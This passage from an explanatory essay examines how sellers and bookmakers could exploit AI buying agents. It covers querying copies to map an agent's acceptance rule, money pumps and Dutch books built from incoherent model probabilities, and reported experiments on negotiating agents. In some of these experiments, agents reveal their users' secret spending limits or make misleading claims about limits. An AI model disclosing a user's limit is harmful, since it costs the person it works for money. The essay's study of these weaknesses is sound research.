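Finding a cycle of preferences takes more comparisons. With three phone plans, an exploiter has to ask about three pairs. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so an agent that answered at random would have a cycle in a quarter of such trios. If an agent is nearly coherent, the exploiter may have to search much longer.

To be sure that an agent has no cycles among 100 plans, the exploiter must check all 4,950 pairs. Even if every answer except the one comparing the first and last plans fits a single ranking, the agent might still prefer the last plan to the first, which would create a cycle. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that the number of comparisons needed to find the "top cycle" also grows with the square of the number of options. The top cycle is the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside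 the group. By contrast, the seller can find the cash valuations of all 100 plans with 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

Some contradictions remain hard to find even after the exploiter has all the answers. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who thinks that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and whose data show each gene in 60% of patients. The belief and the data can't both be right, because 60% for each gene means an average of 1.8 genes per patient, and the doctor's belief requires an average of at least 2.

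Suppose an agent has matching betting quotients of 0.6 on each of the three genes and, for each pair of genes, 1 that a patient has at least one of the two. A bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on each of the three pairs for $1, and buys from it a $1 ticket on each gene for 60 cents. The agent has paid $3 and received $1.80, so it starts $1.20 down.

| Genes the patient has | Agent collects on pair tickets | Agent pays on gene tickets | Agent's overall result |
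|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | $0 | −$1.20 |
| one | $2 | $1 | −$0.20 |
| two | $3 | $2 | −$0.20 |
| three | $3 | $3 | −$1.20 |

The agent loses at least 20 cents on any patient. But any five of the six quotients are coherent together, so an exploiter that checked every set of five or fewer would find nothing wrong.

A thousand claims contain about 1.4 quadrillion sets of six, too many to check one by one. The exploiter can test all the claims together with a linear program, but the program has to account for every possible combination of basic facts. Three genes give eight combinations, and 30 give more than a billion. Finger describes a method that generates only the combinations it needs, which often saves a lot of work, but the general problem is NP-complete.

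This is weak protection for the agent, because an exploiter can make money from one contradiction without finding the others or proving that there are none. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, shows with shopping records how much easier it is to estimate inconsistency than to calculate it exactly. The index is the share of a shopper's spending in a cycle that an arbitrageur could take. For the shopper who bought apples and pears in the wrong weeks, it is $2 out of $10, or 20%. A record of only 25 shopping trips has about 1.18 trillion possible cycles of length ten, and calculating the exact average over all the profitable cycles is NP-hard. But Kader estimates the average within seconds by sampling cycles, for 396 households with inconsistent records. Cycles of at most four trips give almost the same answer, so an exploiter that looks only at short cycles would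 miss little about how inconsistent these households are.

### A complete acceptance rule contains both

An agent's complete acceptance rule contains all its valuations and contradictions, though finding the contradictions may take a lot of computing. Mapping the rule by querying copies therefore makes both easier to exploit.

A bookmaker trading live with an agent has to place real bets to learn its betting quotients, and can lose money on them before finding a contradiction. The agent's owner may also notice the strange offers. With copies, the bookmaker can search for contradictions privately and offer the real agent only the bets that work. It can also have copies make purchases at prices it chooses, which produces the kind of purchase record that Lanier and colleagues use to calculate the total an arbitrageur could take from a consumer.

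Partial knowledge of an agent's preferences is more useful to a seller than to a bookmaker. After ten questions, the seller can charge the agent its full valuation for one item, while the bookmaker may or may not have found a contradiction. If the agent is badly incoherent, the bookmaker will probably find one almost as quickly.

Coherence also lets an exploiter predict an agent's choices from fewer queries. Binary search assumes that a buyer who refuses $101 will also refuse $102, and that a buyer who accepts $100 will also accept $99. Likewise, an exploiter that knows an agent is coherent and has measured its valuations of 100 phone plans can predict how the agent will answer all 4,950 questions about swapping one plan for another. If the agent is incoherent, the exploiter has to ask about each swap separately.

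An agent that remembers earlier trades has a longer acceptance rule, because its answer to an offer may depend on what came before. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that someone with cyclic preferences who sees a money pump coming can refuse the trade that would complete the cycle. An exploiter that asked a separate copy about each pair would find the cycle and wrongly expect to profit from it. Taking a single copy through the whole series of trades would be a better test, because it would show whether that copy stops. Every possible history of offers may need its own test, so nobody is likely to have the complete rule of an agent with a long memory.

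An agent may randomise unpredictably, as in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), or change its answer when the exploiter rewords an offer. The exploiter must then ask each question many times, and learns only the probability that the agent will accept.

### What a public copy lacks

A seller can usually query the same model that a shopper uses, but not with the shopper's instructions, which often contain the shopper's valuation. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tests negotiations between AI agents, puts the user's maximum budget in the buyer's system prompt, the private text that tells a model what to do. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives each agent its reservation price in the same way and tells the agent that the other side won't see it.

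Querying a public copy of an agent shows a seller how the agent responds to instructions, but not what a particular user will pay. The seller can give copies budgets of $50, $100 and $200 and record the highest price each accepts. It may learn that the model always stops exactly at its budget, or that it will go 5% over if the seller claims to have another buyer.

The seller can combine what it learns from querying copies with what it sees in the live sale. If copies always open by offering 60% of their budget, a live opening offer of $60 reveals a budget of $100. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) blocked this inference by making every buyer open at 25–30% of the list price whatever its budget, so the seller had to infer the budgets from the rest of the conversation.

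Unlike valuations that users set, many contradictions come from the model, so querying a public copy can reveal them. If a model puts 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain, a public copy will show it, and the same pair of bets may work against every user whose agent runs on that model and has permission to bet. A public copy can also reveal a valuation if the user never set one. When a shopper asks an agent to buy "some decent headphones" without giving a limit, the model's default sets the most the agent will pay, and the seller can find that figure by asking a public copy ten questions.

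To map a particular user's valuation, the seller needs a copy of the agent that includes the user's instructions and any saved history of past purchases. The company that runs the agent could make one, and so could anyone who steals the files. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that software agents could keep hidden copies of information they have promised to forget, and describe "one-time programs", which run once and then delete their secrets. Even an exact copy can go out of date. A copy of the traveller's agent made the day before the burglary would have refused to sell her phone for $100.

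## What have experiments on language models found about each route?

A seller that can query only a public copy of a shopping agent doesn't have the user's instructions, so it may not know the user's valuation. Alavi and Nozari tested whether a seller could work out the valuation from the live conversation. They simulated 720 shopping trips for wireless headphones, each a chat of up to four turns between a buying agent and a selling agent. A third agent then read each transcript and estimated the most the buyer would have paid.

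In half of the chats, the buying agent had a dollar budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. In the other half, it had a description of the customer and no dollar figure. The six customers described included a graduate student on a very tight budget, a consultant who travels often, and an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on equipment at home. Alavi and Nozari assigned each description a valuation, from $50 for the student to $500 for the audiophile, and kept these figures from all the agents. The secret budgets were the same six amounts.

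| Valuation | Average estimate, described customer | Average estimate, secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Each extra dollar of valuation raised the estimate by about $1.00 for described customers but by only 21 cents for secret budgets. The average error was $48 for described customers and $92 for secret budgets.

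Alavi and Nozari's explanation is that an agent given only a number asks the same general questions whatever the number is, while an agent given a description of a customer shops as that customer would. The student's agent asked whether a better model was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and did not object to a price of $399.99.

Having another model delete every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the transcripts made little difference, and the slope was still 0.93. Alavi and Nozari also rewrote the descriptions given to the buying agents to leave out every word about money. The slope fell to 0.85, and the average estimate for the student rose to $142.

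Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role in the experiment, so the buyer and the estimator probably had similar ideas about what a consultant would spend. Nobody checked whether the consultant's agent would have refused to pay $210. The researchers also used their own judgement to set the described customers' valuations. When Alavi and Nozari wrote three different descriptions of a $300 customer, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480.

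### What are the estimates worth to a seller?

The study measured estimates, not the prices charged. The selling agent had a fixed list of prices, from $49.99 to $399.99, and could discount them by at most 10%.

A seller that charged these average estimates would sell to none of the six described customers, because each estimate is above the customer's assigned valuation. Suppose the seller learned to cut each estimate by a quarter, the headphones cost nothing to supply, and there was one customer at each valuation. The $50 customer still wouldn't buy, but the other five would pay about $1,060 in total. The best single price would earn $600, and charging each customer their full valuation would earn $1,300.

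With the estimates for secret budgets, the same rule would earn $602, barely more than the single price would earn. These figures use average estimates. Individual estimates vary, so a real seller would lose more sales.

A series of offers can also reveal a budget. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent with a secret limit of $3,000 for an insurance premium. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets from $2,000 to $8,000 and trained three kinds of prediction software on the offers, which estimated the budget to within $300 in 82–83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range was that accurate in about 10% of cases.

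The negotiator in that simulation was a formula, not a language model. Its offers rose along a smooth curve that would reach the budget in the last round, which made the budget unusually easy to predict. When Rani added random noise to the offers, the same software succeeded in only 33–40% of cases.

### The cost of stating a limit

An agent may also tell the other side its user's limit. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much users lose this way with a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. In each scenario, an agent negotiates for a user over something like a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. The user has set a limit, and a fixed script plays the other side. If the agent states the limit, the script offers exactly that amount and never improves on it.

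A deal at the agent's limit scores 0, and the best deal a faithful agent could get scores 1. A careful agent that followed fixed rules averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit and left its strategy unchanged, the score fell to 0.00.

Liu ran the same experiment on two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, by adding the sentence to their first message. The score fell by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen in negotiations that ended in a deal whether or not the sentence was added, and where the model had not revealed its limit unprompted. If the best possible deal was worth $60 more than the limit, the sentence would cost the user $18 or $19. The average fall across all negotiations was smaller, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.12 for Qwen, partly because the models had often revealed their limits already.

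Liu tested 17 models with publicly available weights. Depending on the model, the agent revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. All but one model revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165, but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider settled at $145.

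The measured loss is a worst case, because Liu wrote the script to take full advantage of any disclosure. Liu points out that language models playing the other side often don't.

### Informed sellers that get less

*Used Car Salesbots?* gives the main evidence of this failure. Its agents bargained over groceries such as rice, salt and soap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so there was always a price both could accept.

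Each side knew its own limit exactly, but knew either the exact figure or only the range for the other side's limit. This gave four cases: both sides knew the other's exact limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The same model played both sides, and each model bargained 80 times in each case.

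The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Both knew | Only the seller knew | Only the buyer knew | Neither knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 67% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 64% | 60% |

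In all five models, a side that knew more than its opponent got less than half of the surplus. Telling only the seller the buyer's exact limit lowered the seller's share by 15 to 19 percentage points compared with when neither side knew the other's limit. Claude Sonnet's share, for example, fell from 47% to 29%. This is the clearest comparison because the buyer had the same information in both cases. Buyers' shares also fell, by 6 to 21 points, when they learned the seller's limit.

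An agent that knew only the range tended to open near the end that favoured it. Its first price was beyond the other side's true limit in 66–71% of negotiations, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew the limits. It then made concessions, but its opening price was so favourable that it still got the better deal. Informed agents opened less aggressively and conceded more. They also made misleading claims about their own limits, but this did not get them a better price.

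To check whether the messages explained the result, the researchers had GPT-5.2 bargain with prices alone. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. Most of the effect therefore came from the prices the agents offered. *Used Car Salesbots?* also cites work by Cosentino and colleagues, whose language-model negotiators judged their opponents accurately but failed to use those judgments to win concessions.

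A seller that leaves the bargaining to one of these models might therefore do better not to tell it the buyer's limit. But this gives little protection to a buyer whose valuation is known, because a seller needs to be able to make a final offer to take the whole surplus, and neither side in the experiment could make one. A shop that can post a fixed price doesn't need bargaining skill. It can use a language model to estimate the buyer's valuation and ordinary software to fix the price just below it.

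Training can also teach a model to bargain harder. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit and had it bargain with an untrained copy. When the trained model was a seller that knew the buyer's limit, the price rose by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so on average the buyer did worse than if it had refused to trade. Qwen3-8B had not shown the disadvantage of being informed before training, so we can't tell from this whether training would remove it in the larger models.

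Some models can get a good price without knowing the other side's limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models that could not see each other's limits. The model that won the largest share of the surplus also completed the most deals. It opened far above cost and then lowered its price enough to close the deal.

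Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination through a series of offers. Buyers that accept early pay more than buyers that hold out, so the seller can charge them different prices without knowing their valuations in advance. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals. Some models accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

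### Contradictory probabilities

Andrews and Sarkar made the most detailed measurements for the bookmaker's route. They calculated arbitrage profit, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total face value that someone could make from a model's forecasts of stock returns.

The researchers chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. For each one, they gave a model the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. The standard deviation measures how much the stock's return usually varies from day to day. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked for each event's probability in a separate session.

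The earlier example with two neighbouring ranges comes from this test. A model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either. If it would trade $100 tickets on these outcomes at prices matching its probabilities, an exploiter could buy the first two from it for $78.33 and sell it the third for $81.67. The payouts would cancel out, so the exploiter would keep $3.34 whatever the stock did.

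Across 15 models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since the arbitrage profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, making Mistral's answers coherent would mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Profits also varied between stocks and dates. GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six, so an exploiter that could choose its cases would earn more than the average.

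Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores, which average the squared errors of the probabilities, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the arbitrage profits a bookmaker could make from their forecasts differed by a factor of about 100.

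### What makes the contradictions larger or smaller

An exploiter usually chooses the wording of its offers, and the wording can make a model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short, irrelevant remarks to their questions to GPT-OSS-120B, such as a mention that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks made the answers significantly less coherent, and some raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging remarks expressed optimism about the stock, and another gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

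Useful information did not always make the model's answers more coherent. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but telling it to count the returns itself made its answers much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also increased the arbitrage profit.

An exploiter can make more arbitrage profit by asking about events that depend on each other. When Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about two stocks separately and then added questions about both together, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's average profit in the main test. Profit also rose when they kept the number of questions the same but chose ones with closer logical connections.

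GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging its answers improved coherence only slightly, so these contradictions were not mainly random noise. An exploiter could therefore question a copy of an agent and expect mostly the same answers from the live agent, as long as the questions were worded the same way and the live agent had seen nothing else that might change its answers.

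The contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one message. The remaining arbitrage profit was about what rounding the answers to four decimal places would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers worse. These experiments tested only GPT-OSS-120B on questions about stock returns, so other models and subjects may give different results.

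Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and questions. For each of 30 forecasting questions on subjects such as politics, technology and film, they asked the models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether a bookmaker could build a Dutch book. The tests covered three of the mistakes described earlier, such as giving a higher probability to a narrower event.

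When the related questions were in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and mistake. When they were in the same conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The older Qwen-2.5-32B also improved markedly. The high rates across separate conversations don't show that the losses would be large, because a mismatch of any size counted.

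The models therefore seem able to follow the rules of probability when they can see all the related answers. An exploiter that questioned memoryless copies one event at a time could find a Dutch book that fails against the live agent, because the agent sees the bets together and changes its prices. To avoid this, the exploiter would have to offer each bet in a separate session to an agent that keeps no record of its bets across sessions.

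### Why would a model's answer depend on the wording?

Dragonevskiy offers one explanation, based on how language models learn to predict text. Suppose half of the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it write informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one.

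This is sensible within the training data, where style is evidence about who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. By asking informally, an exploiter could buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then sell it back for 80 cents by asking formally. The exploiter would keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the model already predicts that text perfectly.

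Dragonevskiy also tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probabilities were close to coherent when all the questions had the same format. The arbitrage profit reached 0.15 across different formats or between a claim and its negation. The worst results came from the largest of these models, on facts about which it was uncertain.

Training a model against an opponent that searched for profitable bets cut the profit from negations by about 99%. In half of the first training runs, however, the model became coherent by giving uninformative answers. Adding a reward for well-calibrated probabilities to the training objective fixed this without making the model less accurate. But in later tests, a 7-billion-parameter model with near-zero incoherence was almost completely confident in most of its answers. A bookmaker could no longer guarantee a profit against such a model, but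 a bettor who knew which of its answers were wrong could win a lot from it.

### Preference cycles

Researchers have found less evidence of cycles in language models' preferences. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) had several versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, then tested the choices against two statistical models of transitive preference. One was weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if an agent picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it also picks A over C at least half the time. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct failed both tests at once.

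*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models rarely produced cycles when they chose from separate menus of risky options. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, so they could not reason first. Their choices therefore show the preferences a model starts from when a user leaves part of the decision to it.

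A model whose choices contain no cycle may still set prices that contradict those choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models compared 28 pairs of gambles and, in separate sessions, put a price on each gamble. They often chose the safer gamble in a pair but put a higher price on the riskier one, which had a larger prize. Psychologists found the same inconsistency in people in the 1970s.

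Suppose a model prices the safe gamble at $5 and the risky one at $6 but prefers the safe one, and that it will both buy and sell at the prices it names. An exploiter could sell it the risky gamble for $6, swap that for the safe one, and buy the safe one back for $5. The model would then have neither gamble and $1 less. But if $6 was only the lowest price at which it would sell the risky gamble, it might refuse to buy at that price, and the scheme would fail.

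These experiments recorded choices and prices, but a money pump also requires the agent to pay for each swap and to keep paying after it has seen the same options come round again. The closest evidence is a 2025 study by Chadwick and colleagues. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, they observed that an exploiter could directly use language models' intransitive preferences to build money pumps and their incoherent probabilities to build Dutch books. It is easier to show that a model's stated preferences allow a pump than to show that the model would keep paying. A direct test would give a model an account balance, charge it a small fee for each swap, and count how many times it went round the cycle before it stopped.

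### How large would the bets have to be?

We can use these results to compare the two routes in dollars. A seller that knows the valuation of the $100 buyer can make $60 from the sale of one item. To make $60 from contradictory probabilities instead, an exploiter needs tickets with a total face value of $60 divided by the arbitrage profit:

| Model and conditions | Arbitrage profit | Stakes needed to take $60 |
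|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, all 14 questions in one message | about 0.00005 | about $1.2 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B, separate questions | 0.0021 | about $29,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with a damaging irrelevant remark | about 0.02 | about $3,000 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, separate questions | 0.199 | about $300 |

The three-ticket example falls between these figures. Each set has a face value of $300 and earns the exploiter $3.34, so the exploiter would need 18 sets, with a total face value of $5,400.

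The calculation assumes that the models would accept bets at their stated probabilities, which nobody tested. A model that gives a forecast of 0.4 might refuse to bet at that price, or consider the question more carefully once money is involved. The agent would also need enough money to cover its stakes. With $1,000, it could probably cover $300 of stakes, but it might not be able to cover $29,000 unless the bookmaker let its winning tickets offset its losing ones.

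## Can an agent keep part of the surplus when its acceptance rule is known?

A seller can make $60 from the $100 buyer only because the buyer accepts every price up to its valuation. Suppose the owner programs the buyer to refuse any price above $70. A seller that questions copies of the agent finds that they accept $70 and refuse $71, so it charges the real agent $70 and each side gains $30. Even if the seller also knows that the item is worth $100 to the owner, it can't use this to charge more, because the agent won't pay more than $70.

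The buyer now benefits when the seller knows the agent's acceptance rule. A seller who knew the valuation but had never tested the agent would ask for $100, the agent would refuse, and both sides would get nothing.

A lower cap is better still for the owner. At $41, the buyer keeps $59 and the seller makes $1, which is more than it would make by not selling. In the earlier examples, the seller could take the whole surplus because it made the final offer. A cap works like a final offer from the buyer, which the owner sets before the seller chooses a price.

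Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated the same tactic with a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller can see that he won't pay it. Schelling also imagined a buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months. He wrote that such commitments "permanently change, for all practical purposes, the 'true' reservation prices".

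The commitment works only if the seller can see it. A buyer normally has to make it visible, with a recorded bet or a public announcement. When the seller maps the buyer's acceptance rule offline, the buyer doesn't have to do this, because the seller is already looking for the cap.

### Why would anyone believe the refusal?

When the agent refuses $99, it gives up a gain of $1. Game theorists study this choice in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The reference page *ultimatum game* treats it as a model of a sale between the only person in town selling a used car and the only person who wants to buy one. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains that, in the standard solution, a rational responder never rejects a positive offer, because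 rejecting it pays zero. A seller who expects the buyer to reason this way will ignore any threat to refuse $99.

The argument doesn't apply to a fixed program, because the program doesn't reconsider when the offer arrives. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in experiments, delegating to a programmed agent seems to stop people from changing course during the game. In one set of bargaining experiments, people acted more fairly through programmed agents.

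However, the owner can still override the program. If a seller holds out for $99, the owner may see the refusal and buy the item by hand. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the bet on the house. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing.

An owner could also cheat by giving the public copies a cap of $70 and the live agent a cap of $100. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* lists fake source code, and code that someone changes after sharing it, among the limits of simulation. A seller who suspects such cheating will try $99 on the live agent, and an agent whose cap really is $70 will then lose the sale.

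Even an agent that decides afresh each time can have a reason to refuse $99 if it can't tell a test from a real sale. Suppose it cares about what its owner finally pays. If it is a copy being tested and it accepts, the seller will charge the real agent $99, but if it refuses, the seller will keep searching and settle on $70. Refusing gains $29 in a test and costs $1 in a real sale, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a test is above one in 30. That chance can be much higher. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes a simple model in which a tester runs a first test with probability four-fifths and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. An agent that passes every test then faces an average of 1.44 tests for each real decision, so 59% of its decisions are tests.

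### The trades a cap loses

If the item costs the seller $80 to supply, the $70 cap prevents a sale that would have created $20 of surplus. The seller loses all $20 if it would otherwise have charged $100, while each side loses $10 if the price would have been $90.

An owner who doesn't know the seller's cost has to weigh a better price against the risk of no sale. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. With a cap of t dollars, a sale takes place with probability t/100 and the buyer keeps 100 − t, so its average gain is

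(100 − t) × t/100.

The buyer's average gain is largest at t = 50, where it is $25. A buyer with no cap would pay $100 every time and gain nothing. The cap reduces the seller's average profit from $50 to $12.50. Of that $37.50 loss, $25 goes to the buyer and $12.50 is lost because some sales no longer happen. The owner acts like a monopolist that sets one price for every customer, except that the owner is buying.

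The seller can commit too. If its software will not sell below $90 and the agent will not pay more than $70, there is no sale, although any price between $40 and $100 would benefit both. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and are each bound as soon as they sign. Whoever signs first gets the better deal if the other learns of it before signing, but if both sign before hearing from each other, they are stuck with incompatible demands.

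He added that a party known to be unable to receive messages may have the advantage, because nothing the other side does can deter it from committing. For the same reason, a seller might do better if it could prove that it never questions copies. Owners would then have to raise their caps to its posted price or go without.

Individual sellers will find it hard to resist looking at an agent's acceptance rule. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen, 2007) studied a population of responders with fixed acceptance thresholds and proposers who could pay for information about them. Responders got a larger share of the surplus in the long run when the information was cheaper and more reliable. Proposers as a group were worse off for having the information, even though each of them wanted it.

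People resist this logic to some extent. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) reports an experiment in which proposers could learn the responder's minimum acceptable offer for free. In theory, they should look and offer that minimum, which would give responders most of the money. More proposers looked as the experiment went on, but most of those who looked refused to offer more than half, and a substantial number never looked. The free information therefore hurt proposers only a little. Pricing software that maximises profit would still sell to a buyer who takes $59 of the $60.

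A cap that the seller can't observe may harm the buyer. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that responders in an ultimatum game got a smaller share when they used a delegate and the proposer didn't observe the delegation, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers. However, *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which hidden delegation helps, depending on how likely the other side is to observe it, whether the game might be repeated, and whether the delegate has instructions or incentives.

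### Is a capped agent coherent?

Suppose an agent won't pay more than $70 for an item worth $100 to its owner. If it only ever buys the item, it behaves exactly like an agent that values the item at $70. Its choices aren't contradictory, because one utility function represents them. If it can also sell, it may have two prices for the same item. For example, it might still pay no more than $70 but, once it has the item, refuse to sell for less than $100.

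An exploiter can't make money from this gap. To return the agent to its starting position, the exploiter would have to sell it the item for at most $70 and buy it back for at least $100, and would lose at least $30 each time. The exploiter could profit only if the gap were reversed, so that the agent bought at $100 and sold at $70, losing $30 per cycle.

The capped agent accepts only trades that an uncapped agent with the same valuations would accept, so the inequality that protects a coherent agent also applies to it. Refusing more offers therefore can't create a money pump, even if no single utility function in dollars now describes the agent's choices.

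A gap between buying and selling prices can remove the loss caused by incoherent betting quotients. Suppose the storm bettor, with quotients of 0.6 on a storm and 0.5 on no storm, pays 5 cents less than its quotient when it buys a $1 ticket and charges 5 cents more when it sells one. It then pays 55 and 45 cents for the two tickets and gets back $1, so it no longer loses 10 cents.

Any agent can avoid a guaranteed loss by trading with a large enough margin. If the arbitrage profit is ε, there are coherent quotients within ε of the agent's own. An agent that buys at ε below its quotients and sells at ε above them gets terms at least as good as those coherent quotients would give it. Bets at coherent quotients can't guarantee a loss, so neither can bets on these terms.

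To get this protection, the agent has to refuse some good bets, and the more incoherent it is, the more it has to refuse. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, a margin of one cent on a $1 ticket would have protected GPT-OSS-120B in 94 of the 100 cases. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed about 20 cents on average.

### When does it pay to be simulated?

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives a general way to analyze who gains when one player can predict another's action. It starts with any game in which two players choose their actions at the same time, then gives one of them, the simulator, an additional option. The simulator can pay a cost c to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then choose the best reply. In a sale where the owner chooses a cap and the seller chooses a price, the seller can pay c to see the cap first.

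If someone pays the seller to simulate, so that c is negative, the seller will always simulate and then charge whatever cap it finds. The owner can predict this and sets the cap at $41. The game began with simultaneous choices, but now the owner in effect moves first and the seller responds. Economists call the player who commits first the Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such games in 1934.

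Free simulation allows the same outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the seller always asks for $100 without looking at the cap, and the owner sets the cap at $100. Neither can gain by changing its own choice. The seller already gets the highest possible price, and the owner gets no surplus whatever the cap is, because a lower cap helps only if the seller reads it.

In the cooperative equilibrium of the trust game about Alice's savings, making simulation cheaper reduces how often the company cheats but doesn't change how often Alice simulates its AI. She simulates five times out of six at either cost, while the company cheats 7% of the time when simulation costs $7,000 and would cheat 1% of the time if it cost $1,000. Because Alice simulates only some of the time, she must be indifferent between simulating and not, so the information must be worth exactly what it costs her. The information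 is worth less when the company cheats less, so a lower cost goes with less cheating.

Both players gain from simulation in the trust game. The paper also gives an example in which only the simulated player does. Each cell shows the simulator's payoff, then the simulated player's:

| | Simulated player chooses left | Simulated player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
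| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player chooses left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator replies with down, so the simulator gets 2 and the second player gets 1. If the simulator always simulates first, the second player can choose right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives the simulator 1 and the second player 2. Like refusing $99, choosing right would be a mistake if the other player's move were already fixed, but it is worthwhile because the other player responds to it. Both outcomes are possible when simulation is free, but the original one disappears when simulation is subsidised. The simulator can therefore be worse off for being able to simulate, even when simulation is free and optional.

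In a zero-sum game, simulation cannot help the simulated player. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second pays the first $1, and otherwise the first pays the second $1. Without simulation, the second player can pick at random and win 80 cents a round on average. If the first player can simulate the second for free, it matches every time and wins $1 a round.

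The general proof is short if simulation isn't subsidised. The simulator can ignore its new option and play as before, so it can't get less than the original game's value. The game is zero-sum, and any cost of simulating comes out of the simulator's own payoff, so the simulated player can't get more than before.

An agent can use a known acceptance rule to win a share of the gains from a sale, but against a bookmaker offering a Dutch book, the rule can at best keep the agent's losses at zero. The buyer's refusal matters to the seller because it would destroy $60 of surplus, some of which the seller hopes to get. A bet between two parties who care only about money creates no surplus, so refusing it destroys nothing that the bookmaker would pay to save.

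### Agents that randomise

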